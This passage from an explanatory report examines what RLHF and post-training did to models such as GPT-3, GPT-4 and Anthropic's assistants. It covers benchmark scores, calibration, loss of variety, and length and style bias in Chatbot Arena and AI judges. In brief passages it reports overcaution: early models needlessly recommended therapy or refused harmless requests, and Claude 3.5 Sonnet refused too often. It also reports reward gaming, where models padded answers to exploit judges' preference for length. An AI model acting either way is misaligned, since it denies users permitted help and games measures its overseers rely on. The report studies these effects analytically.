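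The ratings of GPT-3 were evidently near this end of the scale. If two hours' work on a prompt improved them more than a 130-fold increase in size did, the larger size cannot have helped much. The way OpenAI trained GPT-3 probably limited the benefit further. By a later rule of thumb that Davidson and colleagues use elsewhere in their paper, it would have been better to use the same compute to train a smaller model on about 1.1 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. A better-trained large model would have done better in the comparison, though it would probably have been no better at recognizing a request as something to fulfill.

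On many standard language benchmarks, by contrast, Davidson and colleagues found little or no improvement from GPT-3 to InstructGPT. They found a gain of more than 130 on three benchmarks: TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and two tests of summarizing news articles and Reddit posts.

Even the gain on TruthfulQA is doubtful. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their smallest InstructGPT model scored slightly lower on it than a plain GPT-3 of the same size, but according to Davidson and colleagues, the same model beat the largest GPT-3. The two results may come from different scoring methods. If both hold, the smallest plain GPT-3 must also have beaten the largest, without any human feedback, and the ratio of 130 would then mainly reflect that GPT-3 became less truthful on these questions as it grew.

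A compute-equivalent gain can also change with model size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore defines it as a function, f(C), of the compute C that the older method uses. The newer method needs C divided by f(C) to match it. The InstructGPT ratings give a lower bound on f(C) only at the compute of the largest GPT-3. They don't show whether RLHF produced as large a gain for GPT-4, which started from a far better base model.

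### What the training cost

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that RLHF made models more helpful, "more so than a 100x model size increase", with a small fraction of the compute used for pretraining. They measured compute in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a million billion operations a second for a day. SFT of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. Together, the two stages used about 1.8% as much compute as pretraining.

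Davidson and colleagues arrived at about 0.3% by counting tokens. For SFT, they multiplied 13,000 demonstrations by 16 passes and by 2,048 tokens, the longest text GPT-3 could handle. This comes to 426 million tokens, or 0.14% of the 300 billion in pretraining, which agrees with OpenAI's figure. For reinforcement learning, they multiplied 256,000 answers by 2,048 tokens and got 0.17%. OpenAI's figure for that stage is about 1.65%, nearly ten times as high.

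The eight pretraining examples that OpenAI mixed in for every answer account for nearly all of the difference. At 2,048 tokens each, they add up to about 4.2 billion tokens, or 1.4% of pretraining, which brings the total to 1.57% when added to the 0.17% for the answers. The rest plausibly went to generating the answers and running the reward model and the critic, which the token count leaves out. About 85% of the computing power in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage therefore went into ordinary next-word prediction, while the part that learned from people's preferences used about 0.25% as much computing power as pretraining.

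Both estimates cover only the final training run. Lambert points out that developers usually run each stage of post-training many times to find good settings, because they have less theory to guide them than in pretraining. OpenAI tried five learning rates for its largest SFT model alone. Both estimates also leave out the wages it paid contractors. Ouyang and colleagues said that data collection and experimental runs still cost only a fraction as much as GPT-3.

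OpenAI's researchers concluded that spending more on training with human feedback was a better investment at the time than building larger models, at least for the tasks their customers brought. The evidence supports this for a company that had already paid for GPT-3 and wanted its customers to like the answers. Adding 1.8% to the pretraining budget would hardly have changed the model. But the argument depends on having a capable base model, and OpenAI went on to train a much stronger one for GPT-4.

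Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports that until around September 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for training "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering, then gave developers a productive way to use more compute in post-training. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for one such model, DeepSeek-R1, cost about 20% as much as pretraining its base model.

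### Estimates for later models

METR (2024), which tests how well AI systems carry out tasks on their own, tried to measure the effect of OpenAI's post-training on GPT-4. It built agents (programs that let a model take a series of actions) on different versions of OpenAI's models and gave them a mix of fairly easy tasks. Post-training raised GPT-4's performance by 26 percentage points, about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues had guessed that GPT-4 took about ten times the training compute of GPT-3.5. If that is right, the post-training was equivalent to very roughly a tenfold increase in training compute on these tasks. This is much smaller than 3,900, and it covers everything OpenAI did after pretraining, so RLHF's own share could be smaller.

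Epoch AI reached a similar figure in 2025 for a different kind of post-training. It compared o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, with GPT-4o, the non-reasoning model it was probably built from. Epoch AI fitted a curve relating the scores of OpenAI's earlier models to their pretraining compute, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On a test of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. Across three tests and several pairs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of around 10.

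These figures are uncertain, partly because the companies don't say which model each one was built on. Reasoning models also use far more compute for each answer. Epoch AI attributed roughly half the gain in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the training and half to the extra time spent on each problem. About 10% of the benchmarks it examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning.

Compute-equivalent gains are only comparable between techniques when they come from the same test and from models of similar size. Extra pretraining compute raises scores on science questions far more than it raised contractors' ratings of GPT-3, so an improvement on those questions is equivalent to a much smaller increase in compute. The difference between InstructGPT's gain and o1's therefore doesn't show that InstructGPT's training was hundreds of times more valuable.

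*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that improvements in post-training make AI development about three times as efficient each year, on top of progress in pretraining. It adds that most of the improvements it counts came between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the period in which RLHF became standard. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. An earlier study of pretraining from 2012 to 2023 found a roughly threefold annual fall. The newer figure includes post-training, but the difference between the two does not measure what post-training added, because the newer figure also includes improvements in pretraining and covers a different period.

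A controlled experiment can avoid many of these problems by varying both kinds of training in the same family of models. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained small models on records of human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning about moves, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles with known solutions. They could then see whether more pretraining or more reinforcement learning gave the better result for a given total compute budget.

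When models were scored by the share of puzzles they solved on the first attempt, reinforcement learning helped more as the compute budget grew. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute to devote to it rose from 5% to 32%. When models were scored by whether at least one of 16 attempts succeeded, reinforcement learning barely helped the larger ones and sometimes made them slightly worse, and extra pretraining was often the better use of compute. Shen and colleagues used automatic rewards instead of human preferences, so their percentages don't apply to InstructGPT. But the same dependence on the measure would explain how RLHF could raise human ratings of GPT-3's answers more than a hundredfold increase in size, yet barely improve its scores on many of the benchmarks researchers had been using to compare models.

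## What changed on exams and benchmarks, and what did not

OpenAI gave GPT-4 the same exams before and after post-training, and its average score barely changed. Other measures improved or worsened considerably, often depending on the size of the model or the format of the test.

### GPT-4's exam scores

OpenAI gave the post-trained GPT-4 and its base model the multiple-choice parts of 28 tests, including the LSAT, which American law schools use for admissions, and theory exams for sommeliers. The base model averaged 73.7% and the post-trained model 74.0%. The table shows some of these tests, including the two longest.

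| Test | Questions | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT | 100 | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| GRE Quantitative | 40 | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3% | 71.7% |
| SAT Math | 58 | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% | 76.7% |
| Advanced Sommelier | 385 | 74.8% | 77.1% |
| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program | 1,080 | 77.9% | 74.7% |
| Average of all 28 tests | | 73.7% | 74.0% |

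After post-training, scores rose on 13 tests and fell on 15. Most of the big changes amounted to only a few questions. The GRE gain was four questions and the SAT Math loss was three. On a 40-question test with a score near 60%, chance alone typically moves the result by about 8 points. Scores on the four longest tests changed by no more than 3.2 points. The average also gives a 25-question test the same weight as one with 1,080 questions. Across all the tests, the post-trained model got about seven fewer questions right out of more than 3,300, so the two models performed almost equally.

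The method was fair to the base model. Each prompt began with several questions from a similar exam, with correct answers and good explanations, so the base model only had to continue the pattern by writing its own explanation and choosing a letter. The test therefore measured mainly knowledge and reasoning, which is capability in the strictest sense. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's abilities on exams came mostly from pretraining. The result covers everything OpenAI did after pretraining, so reinforcement learning itself can have added little to the scores unless SFT had first lowered them. A better base model made far more difference. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, GPT-4's base model scored 86.4%, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5.

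But the comparison left out free-response questions, such as essays and worked problems, because OpenAI had given these to GPT-4 as plain instructions and thought this probably favored a model trained to follow instructions. Leaving them out was reasonable for a test of knowledge, but it removed the kind of request people mostly make of a chatbot, and with it most of the benefit of elicitation. People don't normally type five solved exam questions into a chatbot before asking their own. The average gain of 0.3 points is therefore good evidence that post-training added little knowledge, but almost no evidence about how much more useful it made GPT-4.

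### A large gain on TruthfulQA

The result was very different on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. GPT-4's base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but the score rose sharply after post-training. Asked whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, for example, GPT-4 correctly chose "yes" over the familiar saying. A base model is likely to repeat the saying because the sentence usually continues that way on the web. The exam results suggest that post-training taught GPT-4 few new facts, so this gain was probably elicitation, in which the model learned to give the true answer instead of the popular one. The size of the gain is somewhat uncertain because OpenAI did not check whether TruthfulQA questions were in the post-training data.

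Results on this benchmark also depend heavily on the scoring method. When people judged InstructGPT's answers, Ouyang and colleagues found small but significant improvements over GPT-3. Automatic scoring showed a much larger gain. By that measure, 25% of the largest GPT-3's answers were both true and informative, compared with 27% after SFT and 69% for InstructGPT. In their acknowledgments, Ouyang and colleagues thank two of the benchmark's creators for pointing out that the automatic scores overstated the gains. Those scores may also explain why Davidson and colleagues credited the smallest InstructGPT with beating the largest GPT-3, since it scored 28.5% to the larger model's 25.1%.

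A model can also be truthful by saying very little. In one version of the test, the prompt told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. The share of InstructGPT's answers that were true rose from 71% to 82%, but the share that were both true and informative fell from 69% to 49%.

### The loss of calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. For 60 of them, it gives its chosen answer a probability of 90% but gets only 45 right (75%). For the other 40, it gives a probability of 60% and gets 24 right (60%). The gap between confidence and accuracy is 15 percentage points in the first group and zero in the second. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of questions in each group, which here is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

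OpenAI measured GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU, using the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.7 percentage points before post-training and 7.4 after.

The formula for the best policy shows how RLHF can do this without removing any knowledge. When the answer is uncertain, a model does best at next-word prediction by dividing probability among the possible answers, whereas training toward a reward favors the better answer. Suppose the starting model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, and that these match their chances of being right. If a correct answer is worth one point more than a wrong one, a reward model based on the same probabilities will score A 0.2 points higher than B. With β at 0.02, as for InstructGPT, the exact solution multiplies the odds of A by exp(10), or about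 22,000, and the probability of A rises from 60% to 99.997%. The model's top answer is still A, so its accuracy doesn't change, but its confidence no longer indicates how likely it is to be right.

The base model's probabilities gave a good picture of its uncertainty, and post-training distorted it, which is close to the reverse of elicitation. The loss matters for software that uses the probabilities, for example to pass doubtful answers to a person. It matters less clearly to someone using a chatbot, who sees only the text. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes a model's internal probabilities from the confidence it states in words ("I am 80% sure") and from behavior such as hedging or declining to answer. The paper cites work in which models trained to follow instructions were sometimes better calibrated in words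 than in their probabilities.

Developers have published little on whether the problem persists. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. They argue that post-training still harms calibration, and they partly blame benchmarks that give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so that guessing can only help. Their position paper includes no new experiments, so it is better evidence of the gap in reporting than of current models' calibration.

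*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the effect depends on the training method and on when confidence is measured. The researchers trained separate copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems, one by SFT on a stronger model's correct solutions and another by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They first compared each model's confidence, before it began reasoning, on pairs of problems, one it went on to solve and one it failed. Higher confidence on the solved problem counted as correct, so guessing would score 50%. The original model scored about 59%, the SFT copy 53% and the reinforcement learning copy only 32%, which means the last tended to be more confident on the problems it failed.

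The ranking reversed when confidence was measured on finished solutions, where the copy trained with reinforcement learning did better than the SFT copy. Li and colleagues had each model solve every problem many times and took the most common answer. Counting only the 10% most confident solutions raised the reinforcement learning copy's accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8% but lowered the SFT copy's from 59.8% to 54.4%. The experiment used automatic rewards, and it tested whether more confident answers are more likely to be correct, which can be true even if all of a model's probabilities are too high. It therefore can't confirm or refute what OpenAI saw in GPT-4, but it is a good reason to doubt that reinforcement learning makes confidence worse in every respect.

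### InstructGPT's alignment tax

Post-training can also lower a model's scores. Researchers call this an alignment tax, and Ouyang and colleagues worried that developers would not adopt a method with a high one. InstructGPT's scores fell mainly on three tests. DROP asks questions about a passage that often require counting or arithmetic, SQuADv2 includes some questions that the passage doesn't answer, and the third tests translation from French to English. The table gives the scores of the models with 175 billion parameters. All three tests compare the model's words with a reference answer, and higher scores are better.

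| Test | Prompt | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | InstructGPT (PPO-ptx) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | No examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP | With examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| SQuADv2 | No examples | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2 | With examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Translation | No examples | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| Translation | With examples | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

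With examples in the prompt, the plain PPO model was 7.5 points behind GPT-3 on DROP, 17.8 on SQuADv2 and 13.3 on translation. PPO-ptx, the InstructGPT variant that mixes in pretraining text, closed about three quarters of the gap on DROP and translation and all of it on SQuADv2. Without examples, PPO-ptx did nearly as well as GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and translation but stayed 12 points behind on DROP.

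Most of that remaining gap appeared before reinforcement learning, since SFT alone had lowered the DROP score by almost 12 points. Yet the SFT model matched GPT-3 when the prompt included examples. It could evidently still do the task, but without examples it no longer answered in the form the test expected. Scoring by word overlap penalizes a correct answer given inside a friendly sentence, so part of the tax may be a change in how the model phrases its answers. The losses that persisted with examples are harder to explain this way, but OpenAI tried only one prompt format for each test, which is too little to establish that the model had lost an ability altogether.

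The alignment tax did not appear on every benchmark. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short description, InstructGPT beat GPT-3 by 82.0% to 79.1% when both were given examples in the prompt. The tax also depended on how long the model was trained. When OpenAI trained its smallest model for twice as long, scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and fell slightly below them, even with pretraining text mixed in.

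### Anthropic's gains in larger models

Anthropic reported a much more favorable result three months after OpenAI introduced InstructGPT. The company's earlier paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), had found that modest steps to make a model helpful, honest and harmless did not harm large models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) then applied full RLHF to models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

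Crowdworkers chatted with a model about anything they liked and, at every turn, chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke the model into bad behavior and chose the more harmful reply. Most of the experiments used about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmfulness. Anthropic started from models it had trained to behave as though every conversation began with examples of a good assistant, which has much the same effect as a prompt. It did not use SFT on written demonstrations, so the study comes closer than OpenAI's exam comparison to isolating RLHF in the narrow sense.

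Crowdworkers preferred the RLHF models to the models they started from, even at sizes more than fifty times smaller than the largest. They liked the results more when Anthropic collected new comparisons from its latest models and retrained about once a week. To check whether more data alone explained this, Bai and colleagues trained two models on equally large sets of comparisons, only one of which included newer data. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the one trained on the newer data. They also preferred the best model's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, although the researchers warned against assuming this would hold for real work.

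On seven standard tests of knowledge, common sense and language, RLHF lowered the average score of the smaller models. It raised the scores of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models when the prompt contained no examples, and left them about the same when the prompt contained examples. This is what one would expect if RLHF elicits abilities a model already has, since worked examples and RLHF both help a model give the kind of answer a question requires, and a model that has one gains little from the other. The larger models improved on every test except TriviaQA, which depends more than the others on stored facts. RLHF also made large models more truthful on TruthfulQA, presumably in part because Anthropic had told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful".

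Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models lose less of what they already know when they learn something new. But two features of the experiment also put small models at a disadvantage. Nearly all the comparisons involved replies from models with 52 billion parameters, and those replies looked quite unlike a small model's own. The multiple-choice questions listed all the options in the prompt, which tended to help large models and hurt small ones. The results are therefore good evidence that the tax is avoidable in large models, but weaker evidence about the size at which it disappears.

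Programming gave a similar result, although the human comparisons contained hardly any code. Anthropic applied RLHF to models that it had already trained on Python, and tested them on HumanEval, where a model writes short functions that must pass automatic tests. Small models got worse and large ones improved. The largest improved whether it had one attempt at each problem or a hundred. The base model must already have had the ability, even though it solved fewer problems when given a hundred attempts at each, because it did slightly better than the RLHF model when Anthropic put a couple of coding examples in its prompt.

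The difference from InstructGPT is surprising because Anthropic mixed no pretraining text into its training. Some of it probably comes from the tests, since most of Anthropic's were multiple choice, while InstructGPT did worst when it had to write an answer that matched a reference. Supervised fine-tuning may explain more of it, since it had already lowered several of OpenAI's scores before reinforcement learning began.

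Neither set of tests would detect a model that knows the answer but declines to give it. Some of Anthropic's early RLHF models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure, and an early version of GPT-4 refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes. In response, Anthropic used a larger share of ordinary requests for help in training, and OpenAI added a reward for answering safe requests. Before these changes, training had made some of the models' knowledge harder to elicit.

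### Better results on new inputs, less variety

Users often ask for things that the training data did not include. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) tested how well SFT and RLHF handle unfamiliar inputs, using models with 7 billion parameters and GPT-4 as the judge. In one experiment, the models learned to summarize Reddit posts and then summarized news articles. RLHF beat SFT on both, but both did worse on the news articles, by about the same amount.

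RLHF's lead over SFT grew in a harder test. Kirk and colleagues took existing models trained to follow instructions and gave them requests with several steps that built on one another. The RLHF model's performance dropped much less than the SFT model's. When the prompts changed less, the two models' performance dropped by similar amounts. This may help explain why RLHF did so well with the public, whose requests vary far more than any training set. But the SFT model had learned from answers by text-davinci-003, which had itself been trained with RLHF, so the experiment can't show how a model trained on human demonstrations would have compared. The gains were also measured in win rates, which reflect both better elicitation and any other qualities the judge prefers.

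RLHF's gains came with a loss of variety. Kirk and colleagues had the summarization models write 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. They counted the different words and phrases in each set and used another model to measure how similar the summaries were in meaning. On both measures, the RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike than the SFT model's. A third measure, of how often the summaries contradicted or implied one another, showed no meaningful difference. The RLHF model's summaries of different posts also became a little more alike. In early experiments on instruction following, they saw no meaningful loss of variety, though they suspected that their measures worked poorly on long answers.

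Raising β to strengthen the KL penalty, the obvious remedy, made the summaries both worse and less varied. The reward model's scoring alone does not explain the loss of variety, because best-of-16 uses the same reward model to choose among the SFT model's summaries and caused no such loss across different posts.

*Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes the variety of a model's next-word predictions from the variety of its finished answers, and finds that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affect the two differently. Its example of lost variety is ChatGPT, which seemed to know only a handful of jokes. Anthropic encountered the same loss of variety when it tried to measure gender bias. Its RLHF models were less than a tenth as likely as the base models to complete "The CEO was a" with a gendered word, which left few such completions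 to measure.

A narrower range of answers does no harm to a user who wants one good summary, and it may even help. It matters more to a novelist who wants ten different openings, or to a program that tries many solutions and keeps whichever one works. For the program, a model trained with RLHF may no longer solve a problem that the base model would have solved once in a hundred attempts. The chess experiments by Shen and colleagues suggest this can happen, but Anthropic's largest coding model still did better after RLHF when given a hundred attempts. Bai and colleagues had chosen the best sampling settings for each model and each number of attempts, including the temperature, which controls how often a model departs from its most likely words. A higher temperature can restore some of the variety that RLHF removes, so a comparison at a single setting may make the loss look more permanent than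 it is.

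## Public rankings and AI judges as measures of the gain

From 2023 on, anyone could compare and vote on chatbots from different companies on a public website, and researchers increasingly used a strong language model as the judge. The resulting rankings cover far more models than OpenAI's tests with contractors did. But both human voters and AI judges tend to favor long, neatly formatted answers, and training on preferences also tends to produce such answers.

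### Chatbot Arena and rating points

Researchers at UC Berkeley and other universities opened Chatbot Arena in April 2023. A visitor types any request, reads answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Chatbot Arena* that the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. Unlike OpenAI's contractors, these voters judge answers to their own requests, so they know what they wanted. However, nobody checks whether the answer they chose is correct.

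The site first turned votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess. It later switched to fitting the Bradley-Terry model, the formula behind reward models, to all the votes at once. On the chess scale, the gap between two models depends on how often one beats the other:

gap in points = 400 × log10(win rate / (1 − win rate))

A win rate of 50% gives a gap of zero, 64% gives 100 points and 91% gives about 400. A difference of 1 between two reward model scores corresponds to 174 points. The formula also works for results from outside Arena, such as OpenAI's own comparisons:

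| Comparison | Win rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT against plain GPT-3 | 85% | 301 |
| InstructGPT against the SFT model | 73.4% | 176 |
| InstructGPT against prompted GPT-3 | 71% | 156 |
| GPT-4 against GPT-3.5 | 70.2% | 149 |

Unlike win rates, points can be added. If model A is 149 points ahead of B, and B is 149 ahead of C, then A should be 298 ahead of C and beat it about 85% of the time. By this measure, the step from plain GPT-3 to InstructGPT would be twice as large as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The arithmetic assumes that all the models lie on a single scale of quality and that similar judges compare them on similar requests, which is only roughly true.

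### Models as judges

Human votes are too slow and expensive to guide everyday development. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) proposed using GPT-4 as the judge instead. Its test, MT-Bench, has 80 questions on subjects such as writing, mathematics and role-play, each with a follow-up question. GPT-4 either picks the better of two answers or grades each answer out of 10.

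Zheng and colleagues checked GPT-4's judgments against about 3,000 votes they collected from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers from six models. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human judge 85% of the time, while two humans agreed 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures for the first question of each pair were 66% and 63%. GPT-4 also agreed with 87% of Arena votes, leaving out ties.

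These figures partly reflect how easy many of the comparisons were, since the models ranged from a 13-billion-parameter base model to GPT-4. Agreement was only about 70% when the two models were most evenly matched, and approached 100% when they were furthest apart in quality. An AI judge is therefore more reliable for telling a base model from a chatbot than for measuring the effect of one training stage, which usually makes a smaller difference.

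GPT-4 also made mistakes as a judge. When researchers swapped the order of two similar answers, it gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. In 20 judgments of mathematics answers, it accepted a wrong one 14 times, sometimes on problems it could solve itself. This fell to three times when it solved each problem first and used its solution as a reference.

AlpacaEval uses simpler requests. For each of 805 instructions, GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with its own and estimates the probability that the tested model's is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), the test's validation used 20,000 human annotations. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) found a rank correlation of 0.94 between AlpacaEval and Arena, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order.

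### Longer answers in training

RLHF often makes answers longer, and people often like longer answers. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined how much of RLHF's improvement came from length alone. The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of preferences: human choices between answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers from Stack Exchange, and artificial preferences between replies in a dialogue (RLCD).

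The researchers grouped answers whose lengths differed by no more than 20 tokens, then compared the rewards before and after PPO within each group. Any improvement within a group has to come from something other than length.

| Preferences | Average tokens before PPO | After PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Reward model's accuracy | Accuracy of always picking the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
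| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% | 61.5% | 55.7% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% | 80% | 63.1% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 | 257 | 53% | 70% | 59.6% |

The 2% for WebGPT is the least certain of these shares, because PPO lengthened the answers so much that few could be compared with old answers of similar length. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share rose to 15%, but most of the gain still came from length.

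Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer was to a target length. AI judges preferred these answers to the SFT model's about as often as they preferred answers from ordinary PPO. The rates were 56% with the length reward and 58% with ordinary PPO for WebGPT, 64% and 63% for RLCD, and 59% and 58% for Stack Exchange.

Another test by Singhal and colleagues suggests that RLHF does more than add words. They had the SFT model write eight answers and kept the longest. On WebGPT and RLCD, these answers were longer than those from the model trained on length, yet they won only 48% and 52% of comparisons with ordinary SFT answers, so the judges were evidently not just counting words. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty steered the model trained on length away from repetitive padding and toward more descriptive answers. Removing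 the penalty lowered that model's win rates to 53% and 51%, which fits this explanation.

The experiment used small models and, for WebGPT, a reward model barely better than always choosing the longer answer, so the percentages can't be applied to ChatGPT. They do show how easily a weak reward model can train a model to write longer answers. The bias is partly avoidable. When the researchers balanced the Stack Exchange data so that longer answers didn't win more often, PPO produced answers of 148 tokens instead of 257, and AI judges preferred the shorter ones 57% of the time. But the same balancing made results worse on RLCD and left the WebGPT reward model little better than chance.

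### Longer answers in testing

Dubois and colleagues showed how much length could affect AlpacaEval results without any training. They asked GPT-4 Turbo either to give as much detail as possible or to be as concise as possible, and compared the results with its ordinary answers. Its win rate was 64.3% when asked for detail and 22.9% when asked to be concise. This is a difference of 313 Elo points, slightly more than the gap between InstructGPT and plain GPT-3 in OpenAI's ratings. Some of the concise answers may have left out something useful, but one sentence in a prompt can hardly have changed the model's abilities this much.

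To correct for length, Dubois and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts the judge's verdict from which model wrote the answer, how hard the instruction is, and how much the two answers differ in length. They then calculated what the win rate would be if the lengths were equal. With this correction, the same two instructions produced win rates of 51.6% and 41.9%, and the correlation with Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

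The correction changed the ranking considerably. Before it, a small open model from Snorkel AI, trained with DPO and using best-of-16, scored 34.9%, ahead of Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, at 29.0%. After it, the Snorkel model scored 30.0% and Claude 3 Opus scored 40.4%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places. According to Dubois and colleagues, the models that fell furthest were open models trained with RLHF, which suggests that these models had been exploiting the judge's bias toward longer answers.

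Closer agreement with Arena is a good sign, and it suggests that the AI judge had valued length more than people did. But it doesn't prove that the corrected test is free of length bias, because Arena's voters also like long answers.

### Formatting and tone

Arena introduced a similar correction in August 2024, after GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, reached the top of the ranking alongside much larger ones. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* attributed this partly to the model's distinctive use of lists and line breaks, and partly to Claude 3.5 Sonnet refusing too many requests.

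In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang adjusted the ratings for four features of style: length, headings, bold text and lists. Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place on hard prompts.

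Arena later found that tone matters too. It used a language model to classify answers from very negative to very positive, and very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, equivalent to a lead of 100 points. Controlling for tone and emoji as well as formatting lowered the rank of xAI's Grok-3 and raised that of Claude 3.7.

These corrections can remove too much or too little. A model that explains its reasoning may write longer answers that are also more often right, and correcting for length would then take away some of the credit it deserves. Voters may also have wanted the tone they rewarded. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to make fun of them. Properly separating the effects of style and content would require an experiment that changes an answer's style but keeps its content the same.

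### Private tests and the Llama 4 entry

A company can also improve its rank by choosing which model to enter. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied about 2 million Arena battles involving 243 models. They found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions on the site and published a score for only one. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

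Picking the highest of several scores inflates the result even when all the versions are equally good, because every score includes some luck. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The margins of error were around 20 points or more, so chance could explain the 17-point gap between the identical copies. But a company that can publish the higher score still gains from the luck. If 27 identical copies each had a margin of error of 20 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

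The paper's simulations suggested larger gains, but its figures are inconsistent. It gives about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. Arena replied that these numbers depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differed. It put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in. It also said that its policy, published in March 2024, let any company test as many versions as the site had room for.

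Arena is right that fresh votes eventually remove the effect of luck, but a company that has found a version voters actually prefer keeps its advantage. Arena considers this advantage legitimate because a good benchmark should help companies identify their best model. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether voters' preferences are a good target.

Singh and colleagues tested the effect of training for this target by fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters on three mixtures of data, keeping the amount of training the same. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from Arena, the model's win rate against Llama 3.1 8B was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% when Arena data made up 30% of the mixture, and 49.9% when it made up 70%. The model's score on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed between 64% and 67%. Singh and colleagues interpreted these results as overfitting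 to Arena. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and isn't Arena itself. The flat MMLU score is also weak evidence of overfitting, because post-training barely changed GPT-4's exam scores either. The model may have become better at the kinds of requests that Arena's users make.

Llama 4 is a clearer case. Meta advertised Llama 4 Maverick with a second-place Arena score of 1417, but the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", not the model that people could download. Arena published more than 2,000 of that version's battles, and The Decoder (2025) reported that its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customized "to optimize for human preference", and tightened its rules. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that the rules had not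 expressly forbidden such entries and that Meta had labeled this one experimental.

Maverick ranked 15th of 101 models at its release on an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. Its experimental and downloadable versions presumably came from the same base model, so any gap between them on Arena would mostly reflect post-training. But Meta described the experimental version only as optimized for chat, so it is unclear how much RLHF contributed.

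### The defense of style

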